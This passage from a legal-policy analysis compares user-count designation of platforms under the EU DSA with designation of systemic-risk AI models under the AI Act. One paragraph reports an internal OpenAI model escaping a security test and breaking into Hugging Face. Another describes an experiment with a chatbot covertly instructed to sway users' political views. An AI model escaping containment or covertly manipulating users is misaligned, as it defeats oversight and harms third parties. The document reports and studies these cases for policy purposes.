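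The risk assessment reduces the problem of treating unlike services alike, because each provider examines the risks of its own service. A marketplace can concentrate on unsafe goods and a social network on disinformation. Other duties are the same for all designated providers. Amazon objected in particular to having to keep a public archive of advertisements and to offer recommendations without profiling, which it said would make suitable products harder to find. The Court noted that customers who dislike the unprofiled recommendations can switch back. It also held that a public archive lets journalists and consumer groups look for illegal or unsuitable advertising.

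After the judgment, Amazon maintained that its store sells goods and does not spread or amplify opinions, according to eucrim's *GC*. This fairly describes most of what the store does and is a good reason for its risk assessment to differ from TikTok's, but it does not address the concern about dangerous products.

### Telegram below the threshold

The messaging app Telegram is the usual example of a service that seems too harmful to leave undesignated. Its last exact figure was 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024, reported in Reuters' *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). That was about 9 percent of the EU's population. In August 2024 Telegram stopped giving a number, and a Commission spokesperson publicly asked for a precise one, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Its latest declaration, from August 2025, is in Telegram's *User guidance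 for the EU Digital Services Act* and puts the average at "significantly fewer than 45 million".

Telegram says that only "some non-essential elements" of its service may qualify as online platforms. It counts public channels and groups but not closed groups, some of which have tens of thousands of members. Jörg Leichtfried, the Austrian state secretary responsible for state security, wants the Commission to check the user count independently and take closed groups into account, according to UnserTirol24's *Telegram im Visier des Staatsschutzes* (2026). The Commission has been examining since 2024 whether Telegram exceeds the threshold. Telegram's position has some basis, because the DSA's definition of a platform depends on dissemination to the public, but a closed group that 30,000 strangers can read is not necessarily private.

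There is considerable evidence of harm on Telegram. In *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026) describe 19 channels in 19 languages that pose as local news and spread Kremlin-aligned propaganda. They found that Telegram had recorded about 12,000 moderation decisions in 180 days, against more than 194,000 for WhatsApp Channels, a similar service, but they caution that a higher number can also reflect more complaints or excessive removal. The Belgian regulator identified hundreds of cases of terrorist content on Telegram. In the United Kingdom, which the DSA does not cover, the media regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry in April 2026 into alleged child sexual abuse material on the service (*Investigation into the provider of Telegram*, 2026).

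The European Commission told the European Parliament that Telegram must follow the DSA's general rules under the supervision of the Belgian regulator, because its legal representative is in Belgium. For example, it has to let people report illegal content and act on their reports. Terrorist propaganda and child abuse material are illegal whatever the size of the service, so stricter enforcement of the existing duties could address them without a designation.

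The propaganda channels fall into a gap in the rules because their content is misleading but mostly lawful, and only a designated provider must assess and reduce the risk that coordinated campaigns pose to public debate. Yet the network that Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón studied had about 220,000 subscribers at its peak, and sudden jumps in that number suggest that many were fake. Even if all had been real people in the EU, they would have been about half a percent of the DSA's threshold. The example shows that Telegram does little to stop manipulation, but not that the manipulation reached a large part of the population.

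Telegram's critics mostly argue that it has miscounted its users, and they do not reject audience size as a test either. They focus on the count because, under Article 33, the Commission cannot designate a platform with fewer than 45 million users, however dangerous it is.

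## Why audience size fits models less well

The case for counting a platform's users rests on the premises that harm comes from exposure, that regulators can find out how many users there are, and that the provider controls the design. These premises roughly hold for an AI model that runs only in its developer's own popular chatbot, but at least one fails for many other models.

### When harm does not grow with the audience

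A platform mostly endangers its own users, but a model can also help one user harm people who have never used it. If someone used a model to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers, the number of victims would depend on the pathogen or the hospital, and hardly at all on how many other people had accounts. Röttger and colleagues point out in their study for the JRC that experts disagree about how likely such cases are and how bad they would be.

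Audience size still affects risk somewhat, because each additional user might misuse the model. If, hypothetically, one user in a million would try, the chance of having at least one such user is about 0.1 percent among 1,000 users, 10 percent among 100,000 and 95 percent among 3 million. A threshold of 45 million users would therefore apply far too late. The calculation is also valid only if malicious users are spread randomly across models, but someone looking for a dangerous model may well seek out an obscure one.

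A model can do harm before it has any public users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on its servers and downloaded private code, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the intrusion primarily to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". Because that model had no public users, no user threshold would have identified it in advance.

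*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI over this incident and Anthropic over a similar one. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the two companies but said the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to the providers of the most advanced models. In its first months of enforcement, then, the office has focused on the most capable models.

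### Versions that change faster than the average

The DSA averages a platform's audience over six months, which works because a social network is usually the same service in June as it was in January. Developers replace models much faster. Suppose a chatbot has a steady 60 million users a month in the EU, and its developer moves them all to a newly trained model every four months. In any six-month period, each model has users for at most four months, so its average never exceeds 40 million. No model would reach a threshold of 45 million, even though the chatbot always has more users than that.

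Counting users monthly or adding up the users of closely related versions would avoid this problem. Adding up users fits the Commission's view that later updates belong to the same model, so a developer that releases five updates of one pre-trained model could report a single audience for all five. This approach fails when the developer starts again with a new training run, as in the example.

### Four models under an audience test

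How well a user count works also depends on how people get access to the model.

#### A model that stays inside its developer

Some models are used only by the developer's own staff, at least for a time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. A few thousand engineers would fall far below any plausible user threshold, but the compute presumption could apply to such a model from the start if the AI Act covers models used only internally.

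Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, and some lawyers told the press that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the exemption does not cover research aimed at products, and that a model is arguably on the market once its developer builds it into a system that staff use. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it offers to others. On that reading, the Act covers a model that maintains the software behind a public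 chatbot, but may not cover one that has only been tested.

The Hugging Face incident has made it urgent to settle whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not extend to future ones. The answer matters a great deal for designation based on capability, but an audience test would miss an unreleased model even if the Act clearly applied to it.

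#### A model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody keeps a register of users. Röttger and colleagues considered public substitutes, including likes on Hugging Face, Google searches, academic citations and social media mentions, and rejected them all. These have the same weakness as download counts, and interested parties could inflate some of them.

Companies that host an open model for others can count their own users, and Röttger and colleagues would include those users. They would leave out people who run the model on their own machines for personal use, because they are too few to affect a total in the millions. That is sensible for a study of mass influence, but for misuse it leaves out the most worrying person, who runs a private copy so that no company can see what he asks it.

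A user threshold also suits platforms better because they keep control of their services as they grow. A platform that passes 45 million users can still change its recommender system for all of them. If an open model becomes popular a year after release, its developer cannot recall or correct the copies, so duties triggered by a large audience come too late. A compute threshold at least applies while the developer can still decide whether to publish.

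#### A model reached only through other firms' products

A developer with no app of its own might sell API access to 300 companies whose products have 20 million users in the EU. Its records would show only the 300 customers. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting API customers alone would probably understate a model's reach, sometimes substantially, and that the gap is hard to quantify. The developer could ask its customers for their figures, but some might refuse, and a product that switches between several developers' models would need a separate count for each.

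It is also unclear whom to count. Under the DSA, exposure to content is enough to make someone an active recipient. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, by giving it an input to which it responds. This excludes people who read an AI-written article or whose email goes through an AI spam filter. They argue that otherwise practically every internet user would count towards every major model's reach, making the figure meaningless.

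The broader count would be useless, but the narrower one leaves out people the model affects. If letting agencies used a model to rank applications from 2 million tenants, the narrower count would include the agencies' employees but not the tenants, who have the most to lose from a biased ranking.

#### An older model with a mass audience

A user count works best as a trigger for a model that is widely used but no longer among the most capable. Imagine a free homework helper with 30 million users a month, running on a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores well behind the leaders. The compute presumption does not apply to the model, and it is of little use to attackers, who can find better models elsewhere. But if the homework helper gives a slanted account of a war or steers girls away from engineering, it does so in millions of conversations.

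### The case for counting users anyway

Röttger and colleagues base their argument on models of this kind. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed, which can gradually change what each user knows and believes. If enough people use the same model, these changes together affect society. The danger comes mainly from bias, by which they mean a model's tendency to select information or frame a discussion in a particular way.

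They give four examples:

- A model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it could sway public opinion.
- A model that falls back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories could reinforce prejudice.
- A model steeped in American norms could make cultures more alike and serve other users less well.
- A model that gives misleading answers about climate change could spread misconceptions.

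None of this requires frontier capability, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased. A more capable model is not necessarily less biased. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, cites evidence that most larger language models lean slightly left and that size does not make them more centrist.

Bias also arises differently from the dangers of advanced capability. Weapons and cyberattacks mostly involve people who intend harm, whereas a biased answer can affect someone who asks an ordinary question. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so its risks are probably less severe. But they consider those risks "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. On this view, a regulator that looks only at capabilities would prepare for disasters that may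 never happen while neglecting a milder harm that is already under way.

#### How the count would work

One proposal is to count people who send more than N requests to a given model in a month. The proposal leaves N open, but N would be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. The DSA's threshold is lower, since a person who watches one clip in a month counts as a user. The user count a company reports would depend on how it offers the model.

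| How people use the model | What the company reports each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with accounts | Registered users who sent more than N requests | Little; an account is usually one person |
| App or website without accounts | IP addresses that sent more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Customers who made more than N requests | One customer may serve millions of people |

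The regulator would then add up the figures from every company that offers the model. Suppose the developer's own app has 3 million users, another firm's app on the same model has 1.5 million, and the developer has 2,000 API customers. The total is 4,502,000. Including the second app's users makes up for the main weakness of the API figure, which counts the other firm as one customer however many people use its app.

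Adding the apps' users together counts some people twice. If half a million use both apps, the true total is nearer 4 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That may be true for a model with 50 million users, but double counting could decide whether a model near the threshold crosses it, as overcounting can for a platform. They also acknowledge that very little public information exists on how many people use any given model, so nobody can yet test their expectation.

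Companies would have to report only if they exceeded a threshold, which Röttger and colleagues expect to be in the thousands of users. That would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users per model. Because nobody knows in advance how users are distributed, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

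Much of the reporting burden would fall on firms that do not develop models. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for anyone who makes a model available to users, including cloud companies, app makers and employers that host a model for their staff. The AI Act uses the word more narrowly, and the researchers leave open whether the Act would allow the Commission to demand such reports.

They also want the regulator to reassess each model regularly, for instance every month, as its audience changes. This suits the pace at which developers replace models, but the duties can take longer to carry out. A provider could spend three months assessing the risks of a popular model and finish after most of its users had moved to the next one. The DSA avoids frequent changes in designation by keeping a platform designated until it has spent a full year below the threshold.

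#### What it would cost

Röttger and colleagues concede three disadvantages. A test based solely on reach would burden more providers and could draw attention away from frontier capabilities, which some people consider the most critical risk. It would make the law more contentious, because some governments see bias as a social or political matter rather than a technical safety one. The regulator would also need experts in societal effects as well as security, which would be difficult for an evaluation unit that had 36 staff when enforcement began. They do not weigh these disadvantages against the benefits.

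It is also unclear whether designation would help. Röttger and colleagues compared their concerns with the third draft of the Code of Practice, a document in which independent experts set out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. All four risks that the draft singled out came from frontier capabilities. Discrimination and threats to democracy appeared only in a list of other risks that providers might consider. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little about bias. Others were general enough to help, since a provider could test for bias and report the results in the same document as its tests for dangerous capabilities.

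### Do small effects add up?

The argument from reach holds only if each biased conversation has some effect, even a tiny one, and those effects accumulate, either in one person over time or across a population. Röttger and colleagues describe this mechanism but do not measure it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment in the United States, comes closer to testing it than most persuasion research. In most such studies, people have one conversation with a chatbot they have never used before.

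Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and had registered voters from three states use it for everyday tasks for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

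Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on that question alone the effect could be zero. A finer scale, based on three questions, detected a small covert effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

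The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. When the chatbot did try to persuade users, it had little effect. Users whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users whose habits offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

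These results count against the idea that a chatbot shifts each user's views a little more every week. They are less informative about the total effect across a population, where even 1 point can matter. If 20 million voters used such a chatbot and support among them shifted by 1 point, 200,000 would change sides. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. They also expect smaller effects on more polarised issues; they chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it.

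#### Beyond one hidden instruction

The experiment tested a deliberate attempt to change opinion on one policy. The biases that worry Röttger and colleagues usually come from training and can affect answers on any subject. No participant read hundreds of stories with male doctors and female nurses, or received advice that assumed American customs. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, although further training can make a model more persuasive.

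A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one more closely matches the case of a model that argues against AI regulation *whenever someone asks about it*. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some users and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by about 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and much of the shift remained three weeks later. Slanted answers to users' questions therefore seem to shift opinions more than slanted asides do.

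People do not ask chatbots political questions very often. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 involved elections or voting, and about 5.75 percent involved politics, public policy or social issues. The second share is not negligible for a product with millions of users, but most conversations contain little political content that a model could slant.

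Users' suspicion may also limit the effect. Those with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were warned that it was biased against their party. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots shifted people's opinions and budget choices, even against their own party, and recognising the bias gave little protection. An explicit warning before the conversation may protect users better than suspicion that forms during it.

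On this evidence, covert political persuasion by a chatbot is a real but modest risk, while cultural and gender bias remain largely untested. Persuasion that affects each person so weakly matters only across a very large audience. That supports a trigger in the millions, and Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users seems much too low to indicate this risk.

### Different harms and different triggers

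Capability and reach mostly measure different dangers, so they are not really rival triggers. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even with ten users, while one that slants history lessons needs millions of users to have a noticeable effect on society. The European Commission allows for both in its questions and answers on the AI Act, where it describes models as posing systemic risk because they are very capable or because they significantly affect the internal market "for other reasons". It is doubtful that the Act's definitions permit reach alone to be a trigger, but the policy case for monitoring both is sound.

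The two kinds of harm need different remedies, however. Strict protection against theft makes sense for a model with dangerous abilities but is nearly pointless for the homework helper. For bias, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly over time. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can detect it without access to the model's weights.

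For a popular chatbot, it may be better to count the users of the service than the users of the model. The experiment's covert chatbot ran on the same models as the control version, and its bias came entirely from instructions that the operator had added. A count of the model's users would have combined the users of both versions. The operator controls those instructions, and the service keeps its audience when the model changes. Where a chatbot qualifies as a platform or search engine, the DSA already counts the service's users and requires the provider to examine risks to public debate.

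A bias that comes from training can reach many people without triggering either threshold. Suppose 3,000 small products, each with 5,000 users, all run on the same model. Each product is far below 45 million users, and the model's training compute is below the threshold, yet the same bias reaches up to 15 million people. The firms behind the products can soften it with their own instructions, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may not know how many people the model reaches.

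## How much freedom the Commission has to designate

The Commission applies both triggers, so their effect depends partly on how much freedom it has. It may have freedom over the facts (which evidence to believe), the decision (whether to designate once the facts are clear) and timing. For platforms, it has some freedom over the facts, a great deal over timing and almost none over the decision. For models that it designates under Annex XIII, it has considerable freedom over all three.

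### From a user count to a designation

Article 33(4) of the DSA sets out how the Commission designates a platform or search engine:

1. The provider publishes its average monthly active recipients, or the Commission or a national regulator asks for a newer figure.
2. The Commission decides which evidence to use. Garot lists three permitted sources: the published figure, information that a regulator has requested, and any other information the Commission has.
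3. If the Commission relies on anything other than the published figure, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and says that it intends to designate. The provider has 10 working days to respond, and the Commission must take the response into account.
4. The Commission consults the member state where the provider is based, or considers information from that state's regulator. The state has no veto.
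5. If the average is at least 45 million, the Commission must adopt a designation decision.
6. The Commission notifies the provider, whose extra duties begin four months later.

Designation is simple when the provider's own user figure is above the threshold. The Commission designated the pornography site XNXX in July 2024 because the site had reported more than 45 million monthly users (European Commission, *Commission designates adult content platform XNXX as Very Large Online Platform*, 2024).

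### Pornhub's disputed audience

Pornhub, a larger site of the same kind, had published an audience figure well below 45 million. Its operator, Aylo Freesites, is based in Cyprus, so the Commission had to consult Cyprus. The Commission designated Pornhub on 20 December 2023, using its own audience calculation.

Aylo told Brussels Signal (2024) that Pornhub averaged 32 million monthly users in the six months to 31 January 2024. It complained that the Commission had gone ahead with the designation despite the "extensive data and methodology explanations" it had supplied. If the audience was about the same in December 2023, the designation was correct only if the true number was at least 41 percent higher than Aylo's. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *Pornhub challenges EU over online content rules* (2024) said that the Commission stood "fully behind its calculations".

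Aylo sued the Commission on 1 March 2024 (case T-138/24). The General Court's *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), an order on Aylo's request for interim relief, mentions four arguments. Three concern how the Commission applied Article 33, and Aylo's public statements focus on the user count. The fourth challenges Article 39, which requires designated services to keep a public archive of their advertisements. Aylo accepts that it must compile the archive and show it to regulators and approved researchers. It argues that publication would reveal its business secrets to competitors and encourage advertisers to go elsewhere.

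The Commission replied that Aylo could not challenge the duty to keep an archive in this case because the duty comes from Article 39, not the designation decision. It is now raising a similar objection in its appeal in the Amazon case. In July 2024, the President of the General Court found that Aylo's argument about the archive deserved a full examination. Aylo still failed to have the duty suspended while the case continued, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal on that point on 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice dismissed Aylo appeal* (2024). The main case was still pending at the end of July 2026.

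#### Half of Stripchat's visitors

The closest guide to how the Court might treat Pornhub's numbers is its judgment of 14 October 2026 on Stripchat, an adult site that the Commission designated on the same day as Pornhub. Stripchat's operator, Technius, had declared 31.8 million monthly users, while the Commission counted about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. Technius had left out "bounce" visits, generally those that end after a single page. The Court accepted the Commission's method and dismissed the action, as Baldari (2026) reports in *Il Tribunale UE conferma*.

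Technius and the Commission disagreed about who had chosen the underlying data, which came from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Husovec (2024), in *Statement in Intervention*, supported the Commission on behalf of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. In his account, Technius itself had relied on Similarweb, and the Commission accepted the data but rejected the deduction for bounces. That deduction apparently removed almost half of the audience and is hard to reconcile with the DSA's definition of an active recipient, because someone who watches a live stream for twenty minutes and then closes the page has seen hosted content, even if a traffic counter records a bounce.

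Technius had a better argument about the quality of the estimates. According to the official notice of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Technius v Commission* (2024), the company pointed out that Stripchat's estimated users in one country outnumbered its population. Such an error casts doubt on the source, but only a very large error would close a gap of 17 million users. For example, if the country had 1 million inhabitants and 2 million estimated users, removing all 2 million would still leave 60 million users.

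The judgment makes it harder for a provider to get below the threshold by excluding short visits. Whether it also decides Pornhub's case depends on why Aylo's figure was so low, which Aylo did not explain in its statement to Brussels Signal.

#### When the Commission may reject a provider's figure

Husovec reads Article 33(4) as an order of preference among three sources, in which the Commission turns to the other two only if the provider's figure is missing or not credible. In his view, the Commission must accept any credible estimate and reject deductions that have no basis in the DSA. In the fee cases, the General Court found no ranking among the same three sources, but it was interpreting a different article.

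The Commission must hear the provider before rejecting a published user figure, and it must explain why it rejects it. It therefore cannot simply pick the highest estimate it can find. But it has considerable room to decide what counts as credible, especially without a delegated act that sets a common counting method.

### No choice about the result

The Commission must designate a platform once it has established that the platform has 45 million users. Technius argued that Stripchat does not pose the risks the DSA is meant to address, because it is limited to adult entertainment and hosts no political discussions. Husovec replied that the severity and probability of a platform's risks do not affect whether it is designated. They determine how much the provider has to do after designation.

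The user threshold protects companies as well as the public. The Commission cannot designate a small platform because it dislikes the content or exempt a large one because a government asks it to. Political pressure can affect a designation only through how users are counted or when the Commission makes the decision.

### Models classified by law and models chosen by the Commission

The AI Act's capability route gives the Commission even less discretion, at least on paper. The Act itself classifies the model, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the provider does not, the Commission "may" designate the model under Article 52(1), but that decision mainly removes doubt about the model's status.

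The Commission still needs evidence that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Outside firms can estimate a platform's audience, but training compute is often secret, so the Commission may have to ask the provider for the figure or make its own estimate.

Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the enforcement of the Act. It must decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking Annex XIII into account. It must also decide whether to act, because Article 52(4) also uses the word "may". The Commission could find that a model meets the test and still not designate it, for instance because the provider has already taken adequate precautions, whereas it must designate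 a platform with 45 million users.

#### What Annex XIII leaves open

The annex gives its seven criteria no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission's choice of weights can decide whether a model is designated. For example, if the Commission scored two models from 0 to 10 on each criterion and designated any model with a weighted average of at least 7, changing the weights could change which model it designated.

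| | Capability score | Reach score | Average with equal weights | Average with capability counting three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised research model | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| Popular writing assistant | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

If the Commission gave user reach and capability equal weight, it would designate only the writing assistant, whereas if it gave capability three times as much weight as reach, it would designate only the research model. Annex XIII by itself does not rule out either weighting, though the definition of systemic risk would be a reason to give capability more weight. The Act does not require the Commission to use a scoring system.

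The annex also does not specify the date on which a model should be compared with the most advanced ones. A model might be equivalent to them when the Commission opens its file in March but clearly behind them by October. It is also unspecified how much evidence the Commission needs when a provider keeps the size of its model secret and the only benchmark results come from outsiders.

The Commission has criticised qualitative criteria for platforms as slow and uncertain. The same objection applies to Annex XIII, but it is weaker there because the annex only supplements a numerical presumption, so the Commission needs it mainly for unusual models. For example, a model that designs proteins might be dangerous even if it was trained with a fraction of 10^25 FLOP, and no single numerical threshold would pick out both that model and a widely used chatbot model.

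#### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point at the provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work.

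Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. So if the panel discovers that a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone, its alert would more naturally lead to a designation under the capability route. The distinction has little practical effect because the Commission can use either route on its own initiative.

An alert from the panel does not oblige the Commission to designate a model. After informing the AI Board, where the member states sit, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate. The panel's influence therefore depends on the quality of its reasons. A well-documented warning would put political pressure on the Commission to act, because ignoring its own experts would be hard to defend if the model later caused serious harm.

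### What a court could review

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a designation. When a decision involves complex technical assessments, EU courts do not normally replace the Commission's judgment with their own. They check whether the Commission got the facts right, considered everything relevant, gave adequate reasons, followed a fair procedure and avoided manifest errors.

This review can be demanding in practice. On 3 June 2026, the General Court annulled the part of Meta's gatekeeper designation under the DMA that concerned Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertisements section, according to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*. The Commission had relied on data from the three years before the designation. But at the end of July 2023, Meta had limited the number of listings each user could publish, and the feature that the Commission used to identify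 business users had disappeared. The Court found that the Commission had not properly analysed the effect of those changes and had given insufficient reasons for its decision.

The timing of the changes mattered because they came before the designation. Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* that Stripchat, by contrast, used new user figures at a hearing in November 2025 to argue that the Commission should never have designated it. EU courts generally judge a decision on the facts at the time it was adopted, so later figures help only if they are evidence of the audience at that time.

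The Commission could easily make a similar mistake with an AI model. Suppose tests in March showed that a model could run laboratory software without supervision, and the provider removed that ability in July. If the Commission designated the model in September because of the March tests, without considering the change, its decision would be vulnerable in the same way as the one on Marketplace.

The provider could also complain of unequal treatment if the Commission had not designated a rival model with nearly identical results. The Court would probably not prescribe weights for the criteria, but it could require the Commission to explain why it treated the two models differently.

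Procedural requirements would also limit the Commission's freedom to designate. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons, sound administration and the right to be heard among the issues in the Stripchat case. Unlike Article 33(4) of the DSA, Article 52 of the AI Act does not provide for preliminary findings. However, Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. The Commission would therefore have to let a provider comment before designating its model under Annex XIII.

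A court has much less to review when the Commission decides not to designate. Husovec notes that under the DSA, the public can only ask the EU courts to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, and would need evidence that the company is usually best placed to collect. Such a case is even harder under the AI Act, because its wording allows the Commission to designate but does not require it to.

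### Deadlines for companies and for the Commission

Both laws set deadlines mainly for companies.

| Step | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | User figure at least every six months | Notification within two weeks |
| Company responds before designation | 10 working days after preliminary findings | No period in Article 52 |
| Commission adopts a designation | No deadline | No deadline |
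| Extra duties begin after designation | Four months after notification of the decision | No transition period in Article 52 |
| Commission publishes its list | No fixed date | No fixed date |

The Commission has used this freedom in different ways. It adopted the first DSA designations less than ten weeks after the deadline for publishing user numbers, but it did not designate ChatGPT until months after OpenAI had reported an audience above the threshold. It has been looking into Telegram's user numbers since 2024.

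Delay by the Commission has different effects under the two laws. A platform has no extra duties until four months after the Commission designates it. A model with high-impact capabilities has extra duties as soon as it meets that condition, so delay postpones only their enforcement. But a model that qualifies only through designation under Annex XIII has no extra duties until the Commission designates it. Delay is a particular problem here because developers replace models so quickly. If the Commission took nine months to assess a model, the developer might withdraw it just as the designation was made.

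### The AI Act's record up to December 2026

Much less is public about designation under the AI Act than under the DSA, whose designated services are publicly listed. When enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission announced that the scientific panel had 60 members and had recently held its first meeting, so the panel is unlikely to have issued an alert before then. The Commission did not report any alerts or designations in the announcement, or how many providers had notified a model.

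Providers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, and Epoch AI's incomplete count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP suggests that it should have received a fair number of notifications. It has no duty to announce each one. The formal requests for information that the Commission sent to leading providers in its first months of enforcement are not designations, since it can send them to a provider whose model is already classified as systemic-risk by law.

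The August announcement also did not mention the public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Confidentiality makes such a list difficult to keep up to date, because providers sometimes have to notify the Commission before training ends, and a complete, current list could reveal unannounced products.

That concern is much weaker for models already on sale, and other companies need the information. If the original developer keeps its training compute secret, the list may be the only reliable way for a company that modifies the model to find out whether the extra duties could apply to it.

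## Contesting and leaving a designation

A provider can dispute a designation at the start or try to end it later. Under the DSA, it can argue only that its service does not meet the legal conditions. Under the AI Act, it can also argue that its model is an exception even though it meets the condition.

### What a platform can dispute

A platform can dispute its user count, as Pornhub and Stripchat did, or argue that it is the wrong type of service, as Zalando did. It can also challenge Article 33 itself, as Amazon did. It cannot escape designation by showing that a service with 45 million users is harmless, and the General Court has accepted that the DSA needs no exception for harmless services.

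The Commission cannot exempt a service before designation on the grounds that it is harmless, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice*, a summary of the organisation's intervention in the Stripchat case. A provider that considers its service harmless has to argue this afterwards, in its yearly risk assessment.

Challenging a designation in court does not normally postpone the duties that come with it. Amazon won an order suspending its duty to publish an advertising archive, but the European Commission had the order overturned on appeal. Two pornography sites, Pornhub and later XVideos, asked for similar orders and failed.

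### Arguing that a large model is an exception

Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider has to show that the model presents no systemic risk. Read literally, Article 52(2) covers only models that have high-impact capabilities and are safe for some other reason, so a provider would have no obvious way to argue that its model exceeds the compute threshold but lacks those capabilities.

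The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines solve this problem through the definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present it. The provider can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. This reading is sensible, because a presumption of capability could hardly be rebutted if evidence about capability did not count.

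#### What the Commission accepts as evidence

The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit the benchmark results it has or expects, for example from scaling analyses, which use the scores of smaller models to forecast those of a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
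- the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once.

The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of a successful challenge than one trained with 2 × 10^26, if their expected scores are similar.

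The timing makes this harder because the provider has to present its arguments with its notification, which is often due before training starts. Suppose a company plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects a leading model, but the finished model is disappointing. The company had no good argument when it notified the Commission, and Article 52(2) does not mention a later opportunity to present one.

A provider that objected at the start is in a better position, because the Commission must send it a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file before rejecting its arguments. By then, the provider may have test results to replace its forecasts.

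#### Safeguards do not count

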